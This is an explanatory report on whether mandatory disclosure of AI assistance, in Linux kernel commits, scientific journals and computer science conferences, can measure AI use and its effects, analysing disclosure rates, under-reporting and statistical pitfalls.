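# Mandatory disclosure of AI assistance as a way to measure AI's effects

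## What a disclosure rule must record to serve as a measurement

Disclosure of AI assistance means stating, alongside a piece of work, that software such as a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) helped to make it. Many scientific journals now require this of authors, and some software projects and vulnerability databases have their own rules or data fields for it. The statement may be a sentence at the end of a paper, an answer on a submission form, or a line attached to a source code change. Each of these is a disclosure record, in which somebody states whether, and sometimes how, they used AI to produce one item.

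Editors and project leaders mostly wrote these rules with individual authors and readers in mind. But a mandatory rule covering a whole body of work would also produce a large set of dated records of who used AI and for what. If the records were good enough, researchers could use them to track AI's spread and perhaps learn something about its effects on society. Their quality would depend on what people must record and how many of them do it.

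The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, stated in its version 7.0 form that attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". Contributors were to name the AI tool in a line added to each commit it had helped with (a commit is a recorded change to the source code, with a message describing it). In July 2026 Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, reported on the developers' mailing list that 706 commits in the first release candidate of version 7.2 carried the line, about 5% of the total. He then asked his colleagues what they thought the actual use of LLMs was.

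The number of disclosures alone doesn't show how often developers use AI. If one kernel change in twenty discloses AI help, AI may have helped with only those changes, or it may have helped with half of all changes and developers disclosed it one time in ten.

### Responsibility, warning and statistics

Part of the difficulty is that people want different things from the same rule. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, finds that editorial policies on AI disagree about scope, thresholds, and what disclosure is supposed to achieve. People mostly want such rules to hold a person responsible for the work, warn its readers and reviewers, or provide data for statistics.

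Holding someone responsible for a work depends more on naming that person than on recording AI use. Under the kernel's rules, an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A human must add it and take full responsibility for the contribution. Major journals likewise refuse to list AI models as authors and leave responsibility with the people. That responsibility holds whether or not anyone mentions AI, and for any one paper it does not depend on what other authors do. Mirończuk doubts that disclosure adds much even to accountability. If an author writes that a model suggested some citations, readers still do not know whether the author checked the sources or could defend the claims that rest on them.

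Disclosure can also warn reviewers, which is a different purpose from measurement. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explains that reviewers' time is scarce and that it helps them to know which parts of a contribution came from a tool. A maintainer (a developer who accepts or rejects changes to one part of the kernel) may then ask for extra testing, put the patch at the back of the queue, or refuse it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the disclosure tag in a July 2026 mailing-list discussion, saying it was already useful for many patches in his areas. Christian Brauner argued in his proposal for a shorter tag that two or three plain words would still be enough to alert reviewers to look carefully. Partial compliance is tolerable for this purpose, because a tag on one patch helps its reviewer even if the next ten contributors don't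 disclose their use of AI.

Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, complained in *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) that not everyone followed the rule, that the data were "flawed at best", and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting them. This is a fair criticism of the data as statistics. Kroah-Hartman replied that the tag helps him review, which is also fair but doesn't answer the complaint, because a tag can be a useful warning to reviewers even when the data it produces are useless as statistics.

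The purposes also conflict. If reviewers treat a tagged patch with more suspicion, contributors have a reason to leave the tag off, which makes the count too low. There is some evidence that people think less of those who disclose AI use. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 American lay participants rated delegating research work to a language model as less acceptable than delegating it to a PhD student. They also had less trust in the researcher who used the model to run future projects, and expected worse results. Journal editors and kernel maintainers may well be more forgiving than lay participants, so the experiment is weak evidence of the size of the penalty in either setting. Still, given these results, it is hard to assume that people who disclose AI use are typical of those who use it.

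The EU AI Act requires disclosure as a warning to audiences. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and those who publish deepfakes or unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest to label them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Nobody has to report the marked items to an authority, and the Act's database covers high-risk AI systems, so these duties create no register of the items. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, source code falls outside the marking duty, and text that has passed human review, such as peer review, needs no label. The Act will therefore not supply counts of AI-assisted papers or patches.

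### What a usable statistic needs

A disclosure rule must specify the unit it counts, because AI's measured share depends on that unit. Commits, for example, vary from one corrected letter to thousands of new lines. Suppose a project accepts 100 commits in a week, AI helped with five, and those five contain half of the new code. AI's share is then 5% by commits and 50% by lines. A rule that lets some contributors disclose once for a whole series of patches and others once per patch would not produce either figure.

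The rule also needs a threshold above which help from AI counts as "use". The kernel's guidelines come close to defining one. They apply when a tool, rather than a person, created a meaningful amount of the content. They exempt spelling fixes, completion of variable names, mechanical renaming and reformatting. They cover a new function from a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand, and a change description that a contributor had a tool translate from another language. Under the guidelines, contributors should also mention a tool that only found the problem. For research papers, Resnik and Hosseini (2026), whose scheme Mirończuk summarises, set a different threshold. Disclosure is mandatory when the use is intentional and substantial, optional for editing, finding references or brainstorming, and unnecessary for incidental help such as phrase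 suggestions. Two communities that worked in the same way but followed different rules would therefore report different amounts of AI use.

The kernel's list also covers Coccinelle scripts, a long-established way to rewrite code by fixed rules without a language model. A count of tool disclosures therefore measures AI use only if the record separates AI tools from other tools. Some rule-writers have also preferred not to define when disclosure is required. When David Alan Gilbert proposed a disclosure tag for the kernel in *Tool disclosure tag* (2025), he deliberately left open when a tool would require it. That may be a sensible way to start a discussion among developers, but a percentage based on such a tag has no fixed meaning.

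A disclosure rule must also record the denominator, the number of items to which it applied. This is unusually easy for the kernel, because its public history contains every accepted commit, tagged or not. But the history omits patches that maintainers rejected, and if they reject AI-assisted patches more often, it will understate how much AI-assisted work people submit. Published papers also leave out rejected submissions, and the way a sample of papers is chosen can add another problem. The preprint *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) reports that 14 of 80 recent articles (17.5%) disclosed AI use. Because the 80 were chosen partly for likely exposure to generative AI, through topic, method or writing style, the 17.5% does not estimate the disclosure rate in journals at large. The sample was intended only to show what disclosures look like.

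An item without a disclosure may come from someone who used no AI, used less than the threshold, had never heard of the rule, or preferred not to say. The disclosure may also have been removed. Corbet mentions in *Simplify attribution* (2026) that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping the tags out of patches before applying them. The rule should therefore ask every contributor about AI use and include an explicit "no AI" answer. People can still answer falsely, but a blank becomes a missing answer that an analyst can count and follow up, and a false "no" is a definite claim that an auditor can test. The kernel's tag had no "none" value, and neither does a journal policy under which only users of AI have to write anything.

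The answer should sit in a machine-readable field with a fixed set of values. If it is recorded in a commit trailer, a "key: value" line at the end of a commit message, anyone can count a million commits with a short command. A sentence in an acknowledgements section has to be found and interpreted, and it may contain little information. Of the 14 disclosures in the 80-article sample, eight (57%) were vague acknowledgements with no detail about the tool or its contribution. Only one gave enough detail for a reader to partly reconstruct what the AI had done. Boilerplate disclosure, stock wording that authors can copy from paper to paper, adds to the count but gives the analyst almost no other information.

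Finally, the rule has to stay the same over time. Kernel developers first asked for the name and version of the model. In a later revision of *AI Coding Assistants*, they asked only for the word "LLM". They have since removed that instruction and the sentence about tracking AI's role, although the general guidelines still tell contributors to describe their tools in prose. Each change may have been reasonable, but together they make it impossible to compare one year's tags with the next.

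What a definition covers can also change while its wording stays the same. The version 7.0 text excluded basic tools, such as editors, from what contributors should list. Resnik and Hosseini likewise exempt models embedded in larger systems. As AI features are added to ordinary editors and word processors, exemptions like these cover more AI use, so disclosed use could fall while actual use rises.

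### The disclosure rate and the use share

Suppose a rule meets all of these conditions. Its records still give only the disclosure rate, the proportion of all items that carry a disclosure of AI use. The quantity of interest is usually the use share, the true proportion of items made with AI help above the threshold. Write d for the disclosure rate and p for the use share. Let r be the reporting rate, the proportion of AI-assisted items whose makers say so, and let f be the proportion of the other items that carry a disclosure anyway. Then

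d = p·r + (1 − p)·f

The formula adds two groups of items that carry a disclosure. A fraction p of all items had AI help, and a fraction r of those carry a disclosure. The remaining 1 − p had none, and a fraction f of those carry a disclosure by mistake or for show. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* describes authors who play down AI's part to avoid scrutiny or stigma, which lowers r, and authors who exaggerate slight use to appear transparent, which raises f when their real use is below the threshold. The preprint proposes these motives but does not measure how common either habit is.

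Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 papers a year and authors use AI substantially in 400 of them, so p is 40%. Suppose also that f is zero. In the first year 5% of those authors disclose, so 20 papers carry a disclosure and the disclosure rate is 2%. The next year the editors add a reminder to the submission form, a few colleagues set an example by disclosing, and this reporting rate rises from 5% to 15%. Now 60 papers carry a disclosure and the disclosure rate is 6%. A reader of the records would conclude that AI use had tripled, although it had not changed.

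The disclosure rate can also hide growth in AI use. If the share of papers that use AI doubles from 20% to 40% while the share of those papers that disclose it halves from 20% to 10%, the disclosure rate stays at 4%. Comparisons between groups fail in the same way. A field where 10% of papers use AI and half of those disclose it will have a disclosure rate of 5%, while a field where 40% use AI and a tenth of those disclose it will have a rate of 4% and appear to use AI less.

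If f is zero, meaning that nobody adds the tag without cause, the use share is at least d, because no more than all users can disclose. For the kernel, Corbet's 5% would then mean that AI helped with at least one commit in twenty. How far the use share exceeds d depends on the reporting rate, r. If half of AI-assisted commits carry the tag, the use share is 10%; if a quarter do, it is 20%; if a tenth do, it is 50%. If only 5% do, every commit in the release had AI help. Corbet's impression was that developers widely ignored the rule, which suggests that the use share is in the upper part of this range but doesn't give a specific figure.

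False disclosures matter most where AI use is rare. If 2% of items involve AI, half of those users disclose it, and 1% of non-users also disclose, then true disclosures make up 1% of all items and false ones 0.98%, so about half of the disclosures are wrong. If 40% of items involve AI, the same 1% rate of false disclosure has little effect on the total unless very few real users disclose.

An analyst can follow a trend in AI use even when few users disclose it, as long as the reporting rate r stays constant. When f is zero, the ratio between two years' disclosure rates equals the ratio of the use shares multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rates, and the second ratio is one if reporting has not changed. A rule that 10% of users obey every year therefore tracks growth better than one whose compliance climbs from 10% to 60%. A new mandate is designed to raise compliance, so the trend is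 least reliable in the mandate's first years. Measuring the level of use, rather than its trend, requires an estimate of r from audits, surveys or AI-text detectors (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text).

### Use and effect

Even a perfectly accurate value of p would describe only the use of AI. Measuring AI's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and no disclosure record contains the latter.

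Even complete and honest records of which commits were AI-assisted can't show how many commits a project would have accepted without AI. If a project accepts 1,000 commits in a month, 400 of them AI-assisted, its developers might have written all 1,000 without AI, only more slowly, in which case AI saved them time but added no commits. They might have written only 600, so that AI added 400. Or they might have written 1,100, because reviewing AI-written patches took hours they would otherwise have spent writing their own.

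A natural next step is to compare the AI-assisted items with the rest, for example by how often maintainers later have to undo them. The difference in averages is a mixture:

observed difference = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | AI] + (E[Y₀ | AI] − E[Y₀ | no AI])

Here Y₁ is the outcome an item would have with AI help, Y₀ is its outcome without, and E is the average over the group named after the bar. The first term is the effect of AI on the items where people used it. The term in brackets is the difference the two groups would have shown without AI. For example, if developers give routine fixes to the model and keep the hard problems, AI-assisted commits will look more reliable because the tasks were easier.

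Incomplete disclosure distorts the comparison further, because undisclosed users are counted as non-users. At the earlier use share of 40% and reporting rate of 15%, 60 of 1,000 commits carry a tag and 940 do not, and 340 of those 940 are AI-assisted. If AI doubles the rate at which maintainers undo a change, from 5% to 10%, and developers who disclose are typical of those who use it, maintainers undo 10% of tagged commits and 6.8% of untagged ones. The untagged rate is 6.8% because the group contains 34 undone commits from hidden AI use and 30 from unassisted work. The analyst therefore measures a gap of 3.2 percentage points instead of the true 5. If the developers who disclose are also more careful, the measured gap shrinks again and could change sign.

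What can be measured also depends on what the record contains. Mirończuk points out that two authors can use a model for the same task but treat the result very differently. One has it assemble a pool of candidate references, then reads and judges each source, while the other lets the model's selection determine which sources count. Both could truthfully tick a box marked "literature search". Any effect of AI on what researchers come to believe would come mainly through the second author, but the box does not distinguish between the two.

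## Disclosure of AI use in scientific journals

Scientific journals settled the main points of their AI rules in 2023, soon after some authors began naming ChatGPT as a co-author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, decided that an AI tool cannot be an author and that authors must declare its use. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) took the same position, reasoning that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

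COPE and ICMJE want the declaration in different places. COPE's rule puts it in the Materials and Methods or a similar section. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask about AI at submission, and authors who used it should describe how in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. The submission answers, the cover letter and the paper may therefore each hold a separate disclosure, and readers of the published version can see only the one in the paper.

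Publishers have since set their own detailed rules. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its specialty journals, has asked authors about AI since August 2023. It revised its guidance in August 2026, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). RheumNow reports that authors with reportable AI use must now give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where they used it. They may not use AI for opinion pieces, letters, clinical images or replies to reviewers. Editage, a company that sells editing services, says authors may, under certain conditions, refine their text with standard writing tools without disclosing it.

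In October 2026, JMIR Publications, another medical publisher, began asking a dedicated question about AI use at every submission and resubmission. It prints the answer as a separate section at the end of the article. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026).

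### How many papers carry a disclosure

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in *PNAS* in February 2026, is the largest study of these rules. He and Bu used language models to classify the AI policies, as of January 2025, of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their subject rankings. Of these, 3,556 (about 70%) required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. One of those two, a journal of medical education, explained that its office could not screen for AI consistently. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

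He and Bu then estimated the AI content of the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI content rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Average monthly growth, in logarithms, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.72).

A rule that tells authors to disclose AI use does not tell them to use less of it, so equal growth in AI use at journals with and without a policy would be expected even if every author obeyed. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. Some papers in the "with policy" group must have appeared before the policy existed, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

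He and Bu tested this more directly by counting disclosures. They searched 164,579 full texts, 75,172 of them from 2023 or later, for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1% of the papers from 2023 or later. The quarterly rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but these rates rest on very few papers. The first corresponds to about one disclosure and the last to at most 19, since the sample held only 4,513 papers from 2025.

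Journals with an AI policy made up about 70% of the list and accounted for two-thirds of the disclosures, so there is no obvious sign that a policy made disclosure more common. But 76 papers are too few to be sure, and these journals' share of the sampled papers may have differed from their share of the list.

Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew articles at random from 256 engineering journals, including subscription-only articles, and weighted the 12,866 full texts he obtained to match the journals' whole output. Only one sampled article from 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing. The share of articles disclosing it was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

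Most of those disclosures came from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI. In 2025, 7.0% of the sampled Elsevier articles carried a disclosure, against 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Cokyasar concludes that the overall share "largely records where authors are asked to declare". Cokyasar thinks this also explains why his result differs from that of He and Bu, who relied on PDFs that a script could download. Two-thirds of their full texts came from journals in which more than three-quarters of articles are open access, so their sample contained relatively few papers from subscription journals, such as many of Elsevier's. The difference in dates must also account for some of the gap.

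A change in publishers' shares of a field's articles can therefore look like a change in authors' behaviour. Elsevier's share of the engineering articles grew from 40.4% in 2022 to 46.9% in 2025. At disclosure rates of 7.0% in Elsevier's journals and 1.3% elsewhere, that growth alone would add almost 0.4 percentage points to the field's disclosure rate.

Rates in medicine are similar. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of preprints with AI declarations on medRxiv, a server for health research, rose from 0.53% in 2023 to 1.22% in 2024 and 3.61% in 2025. An automated search produced these figures. About 80% of the declarations it found were real, and it found about 82% of the real ones, so the two errors nearly cancel. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, read 2,046 empirical articles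 from the first half of 2025 and found statements in 51 (2.5%). At least four of the 51 reported no AI use, so the rate of disclosed use was a little lower.

### The 40-to-1 ratio

He and Bu's most quoted figure is that, in the first quarter of 2025, one paper formally disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) restated this ratio as a share, reporting that one in 40 suspected papers discloses AI use. If that were right, the reporting rate would be 2.5%, and an analyst could multiply any disclosure count by 40 to get the true number of papers that used AI.

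But the 40 is based on an estimate of the proportion of AI-generated text in each group's pooled abstracts, not on a count of papers. He and Bu measured how often each adjective occurred in each pool and found the mixture of human-written and AI-generated text that best fitted those frequencies. They borrowed the method from Liang et al. (2025), who had applied it to 1.1 million papers, and they say it gives group-level estimates, not judgments on individual manuscripts.

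If the AI proportion is 40 times the disclosure rate of 0.43%, it is about 17%. The method should estimate 17% if that share of authors had a model write the entire abstract, but also if 34% had a model write half of it. In the second case, there would be nearly 80 users for every disclosure. The lighter the typical use, the more papers it takes to produce the same proportion of AI text.

Other problems bias the ratio in the opposite direction. He and Bu describe their 76 cases as disclosures in the methods or acknowledgements sections. They found that a few journals collect disclosures through the submission system or the cover letter, which readers of the published paper cannot see. They also searched mostly open-access papers, where Cokyasar's results suggest that disclosures are scarcer. The AI estimate may include formulaic human writing, as the paper acknowledges. It also cannot distinguish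 wholesale drafting from light polishing, which some journals exempt from disclosure.

The 40 to 1 ratio compares a share of text in one set of papers with a share of papers in another. It shows that disclosures fall far short of actual AI use, but it shouldn't be used as a correction factor.

### Asking every author

Journals that require every author to answer a question about AI use avoid some of these problems. They know exactly how many manuscripts the question covered, and the answer does not depend on where in the paper an author chose to mention AI.

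BMJ Group began asking authors about their use of AI in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined the answers for 25,114 manuscripts that 49 BMJ Group journals received up to November of that year. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Of those authors, 87% said they had used it to improve the quality of their writing. The monthly rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), which reproduces a MedPage Today report on the BMJ study and a similar one at the JAMA Network.

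That is several times the rate in published papers from the same year, but far below the rates of use that researchers report in surveys. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, the preprint of the BMJ study, cites surveys in which 28% to 76% of respondents had used AI in their research, and concludes that mandatory questions "may have only limited value". The two measures are not quite comparable, because someone who used a chatbot for one paper in ten counts as a user in a survey but should disclose in only one submission in ten. But the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it, and AlFayyad and colleagues also suspect under-reporting.

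*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found declarations of AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) at 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. A later analysis of the same journals, running to October 2025, covered more than 105,000 manuscripts and found an overall rate of 3.3% and a final rate of 5.97%.

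Language and editing accounted for 50.0% of declared AI uses in the first JAMA analysis and 67.7% in the second, which includes nearly all the same manuscripts. The researchers probably sorted the authors' free-text answers differently the second time. New submissions cannot explain the increase, because all of the roughly 1,200 declarations added in the later period would have had to concern language. For the first analysis, the researchers used a language model to identify the categories. Statistics on the purposes of AI use will depend on how researchers sort the answers whenever the form has an open text box instead of a fixed list.

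JAMA's 2026 rules will probably also make its disclosure data hard to compare over time. In the data to October 2025, authors were more likely to disclose AI use in opinion pieces and letters than in original research, with odds about 1.7 to 1.8 times as high. The JAMA Network has now banned AI from those types of article. Authors who still use it there would have to admit breaking the rules to disclose it, so disclosures should fall even if use does not.

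The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has measured both suspected and disclosed AI use in manuscripts submitted to its ten journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts received from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 (2,749 of 11,959), compared with 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. The detector could not distinguish drafting from translation or editing. In a further AACR analysis of 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025, it flagged 36% of abstracts. AI use was disclosed in 9% of submissions, although the journals require disclosure.

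Nine is a quarter of 36, which fits *Nature*'s summary that less than 25% of authors disclosed their use, reproduced in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). But a quarter is an upper limit, because it assumes that the detector flagged every manuscript with a disclosure. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that a detector flagged only 40% of the papers in *JAMA Network Open* whose authors said they had used a language model. If the same held at the AACR, only a tenth of its flagged manuscripts would have carried a disclosure.

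Either way, the AACR had about four flagged manuscripts for each one with a disclosure, while He and Bu had 40. Much of that difference must come from how the two studies collected disclosures.

| Source | Items | Period | Where authors disclosed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers, mostly from open-access journals | 2023 to early 2025 | Published text | 0.1% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, random sample | 2025 | Published text | 3.7% |
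| *Em-ergence of the em-dash* | medRxiv preprints | 2025 | Preprint text | 3.6% |
| Ans and colleagues | 2,046 medical education articles | Early 2025 | Published text | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 JAMA Network submissions | September 2023 to May 2025 | Submission question | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 BMJ Group submissions | April to November 2024 | Submission question | 5.7% |
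| AACR | 7,177 submissions | January to June 2025 | Statement to the journal | 9% |

Rates can be much higher elsewhere, reaching 64% of submissions at one computer science conference according to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026). The table does not rank fields by their use of AI.

The same caution applies to countries. He and Bu found the fastest growth of AI text in non-English-speaking countries, above all China, and at the AACR, authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to use AI as authors elsewhere. Yet in the BMJ study, authors in Asia were less likely to disclose AI use than authors in Europe. The regional groups do not match exactly, so this is only suggestive, but relying on disclosures could easily misidentify the countries where AI use is highest.

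### Why authors stay silent

Some authors hide their use of AI. Ans and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers that asked whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said yes, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

Others do not think the rule applies to them. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text, but not when it checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot that rewrites a clumsy sentence does both at once, so some authors set their own thresholds. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Avi Staiman, who has trained thousands of researchers in the use of AI, describes an early-career researcher who does not report AI use if he could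 have done the task himself and the tool only made it quicker. That is a reasonable view of what matters ethically, but it would exempt almost all editing.

In *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a reader's letter, Perlis and colleagues similarly suspect that disclosure rates at the JAMA Network are low because authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. The BMJ figures fit this explanation. Most authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing, so some authors clearly think they should disclose editing. If many others think they needn't, the disclosure rate partly measures how authors read the question.

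Staiman gives other reasons why authors don't disclose AI use. Some use AI features in Microsoft's office software without quite realizing it. Others find the paperwork a burden, especially when a publisher wants complete chat logs. Some confuse AI use with plagiarism and try to remove its traces, and some know that journals rarely check. His evidence is informal, drawn from conversations in his training sessions, and he owns a company that sells language services to authors. But he has little obvious reason to invent this list, and his company is receiving more requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

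Disclosures may not appear where journals suggest putting them. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, an interview study with editors of health education journals, one editor said that the policy suggested disclosing AI use in the methods section, but that they had not yet seen a disclosure there.

### Does disclosure carry a penalty?

According to Staiman, authors who don't disclose AI use are mainly afraid that an editor or a single reviewer with a low opinion of AI will get their submission rejected. Matsubara adds that journals do not state how they will judge a disclosure. He thinks authors may also fear that an important result in awkward English will raise the question of why they did not use AI.

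Researchers have found some support for this fear. In 2025, Schilke and Reimann argued that AI disclosure erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll reported evidence of a "social evaluation penalty" for people who use AI. He and Bu cite both papers to explain why authors might not disclose AI use. In Niszczota and Conway's experiment, lay participants trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than to a PhD student.

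That experiment compared using AI with using a human assistant, though. An author who has already used AI must instead choose whether to disclose it. To measure the penalty for disclosing, an experimenter would have to give two groups of reviewers the same manuscript, with a disclosure in only one group's copies.

Journals' records offer only a rough substitute. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected before review, or that authors withdrew, were more likely to carry a disclosure than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This is weak evidence of a penalty for disclosure, because the editors may have been reacting to weaker work or to prose that read like a chatbot's. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI-generated text also had a substantially higher rejection rate before review, and most of those manuscripts probably carried no disclosure. The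 JAMA pattern is better evidence that the disclosure rate is lower among published papers than among submissions.

Fear that disclosing AI use will count against a paper can keep authors from reporting it, even if the fear is mistaken. A journal could reduce this fear by collecting the disclosure on a form and hiding it from editors and reviewers until they have made a decision. That should improve the statistics, but the rule exists partly to warn reviewers about AI use, and they would lose that warning.

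### Should journals keep the rules?

Roy Perlis, who edits *JAMA+ AI* and led the JAMA Network study, thinks disclosure is useful even though he considers AI use "absolutely underreported". He argues that being asked makes authors consider, at least briefly, that they are responsible for everything in the article. He and Bu take the slow rise in disclosures as a sign that policies may be making some researchers more open. The rules also give journals something to enforce. JMIR Publications, for example, treats it as misconduct to submit a manuscript written largely by AI without saying so. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford interviews Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist who compares failing to disclose AI use to failing to disclose a conflict of interest and calls it "a lie". Glynn wants publishers to drop the exemption for "light editing" because nobody can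 say where it ends.

One objection is that the rules mostly record harmless uses. Ans and colleagues found that disclosures averaged 43 words, in which authors typically named a tool and said that it had improved the language. They call this "safe" disclosure and suggest that it may be "more performative than informative". Only eight of their 2,046 articles (0.4%) disclosed anything more substantial, such as analysing data or screening studies for a review. At the JAMA Network, statistical modelling and other data analysis made up 13.6% of declared uses, or about 0.45% of all manuscripts. In the BMJ submissions, at most 0.5% of authors declared using AI to collect, analyse or generate data.

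These three figures agree closely, but they do not show that such uses are rare. Authors who let a model choose their statistical test may be at least as reluctant to disclose it as authors who let it polish their prose. Disclosure also has no substitute here. Researchers can use word frequencies to track AI's spread in the writing of papers without any help from authors, but a model that ran the analysis may leave no mark on the wording.

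This suggests that most journals should change their rule and ask every author which tasks AI performed, with data analysis and literature searching as separate items. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of the guidance that ICMJE (2026) added in January, begins by calling the use of AI tools "ubiquitous". If nearly every author uses AI on the text, an editor learns almost nothing from a bare "yes". At a panel recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an editor named Glickman made the same complaint about disclosures that do not give a purpose. Journals would learn more from a list of tasks than from adding up statements that somebody used ChatGPT to improve readability.

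## Disclosure in computer science and mathematics papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and they disclose AI use there far more often than authors do in medical or engineering journals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, by Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science, found disclosures in 64% of the papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. It also found them in 40% of the papers accepted at the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

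### What the conferences ask for

Mohapatra and Pruthi read the policies of 65 leading computer science conferences and found that 35 had guidelines on disclosing AI use. Twenty-nine of these borrowed closely from a professional society, and 21 linked to, mentioned or quoted the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). A change to the ACM's policy can therefore alter what authors record at nearly a third of the 65 conferences.

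None of the societies' policies specifies what details a disclosure should contain. The policies of the IEEE, which represents engineers, and the AAAI, which represents AI researchers, also give little guidance on when or where to disclose. The ACM's earlier policy advised authors who were unsure to "err on the side of caution" and disclose. It exempted spelling and grammar checkers and translation systems, but the ACM expected to revise the policy as these tools became harder to distinguish from generative AI.

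ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section of the paper. EMNLP let them disclose it in either the paper or a submission checklist, which has a question for all authors about whether they used AI assistants in their research, coding or writing.

### Why so many authors disclosed AI use

Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to search the papers for disclosures. They found disclosures in 12,577 of 19,525 ICLR submissions and 1,290 of 3,216 EMNLP papers. On a sample of 100 papers, the model's results exactly matched those of human readers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the ICLR figure includes rejected and withdrawn papers and the EMNLP figure does not. The EMNLP figure probably also leaves out papers whose authors ticked "yes" on the checklist but did not describe what they had used AI for.

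A dedicated section or checklist item probably helps, but it can't be the main reason for the high disclosure rates. BMJ Group asked every author about AI use and got a rate of only 5.7%. The AACR's cancer journals got 9% in the first half of 2025, when many EMNLP authors were writing their papers.

Fear of punishment may have played some part. Some ICLR authors wrote that they were disclosing AI use to comply with the conference's policy, which suggests that they did not see it as optional. However, Mohapatra and Pruthi say that conferences do not strictly enforce such policies. Some organisers want to be stricter. *PoPETs 2027 AI Policy (Proposal)* (pylls, 2026), a draft for a privacy-research venue, would make disclosure mandatory at submission and warns that violations may lead to quick rejection.

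Norms in the field are probably the most important reason. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2025 survey by Andersen and colleagues, in which researchers in quantitative and experimental fields, including computer science, were more open both to using AI and to disclosing it. They also cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) on abstracts with different disclosures. Readers found abstracts clearest when a human had written them and a language model had edited them, and they rated abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Authors who disclose only light editing therefore have little to lose.

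The high rate also makes the ICLR data more useful than any journal's for measuring AI use. Almost all the ICLR disclosures (96.5%) mention editing, so about 62% of all submissions reported using AI for it. If those reports are true, the use share for editing was between 62% and 100%, and the reporting rate was at least 62%. By the same reasoning, the JAMA Network's 2.7% would put the use share anywhere from 2.7% to 100%. Mohapatra and Pruthi also counted statements that the authors had used no AI as disclosures, but these can make up at most 3.5% of the ICLR disclosures.

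### What the statements contain

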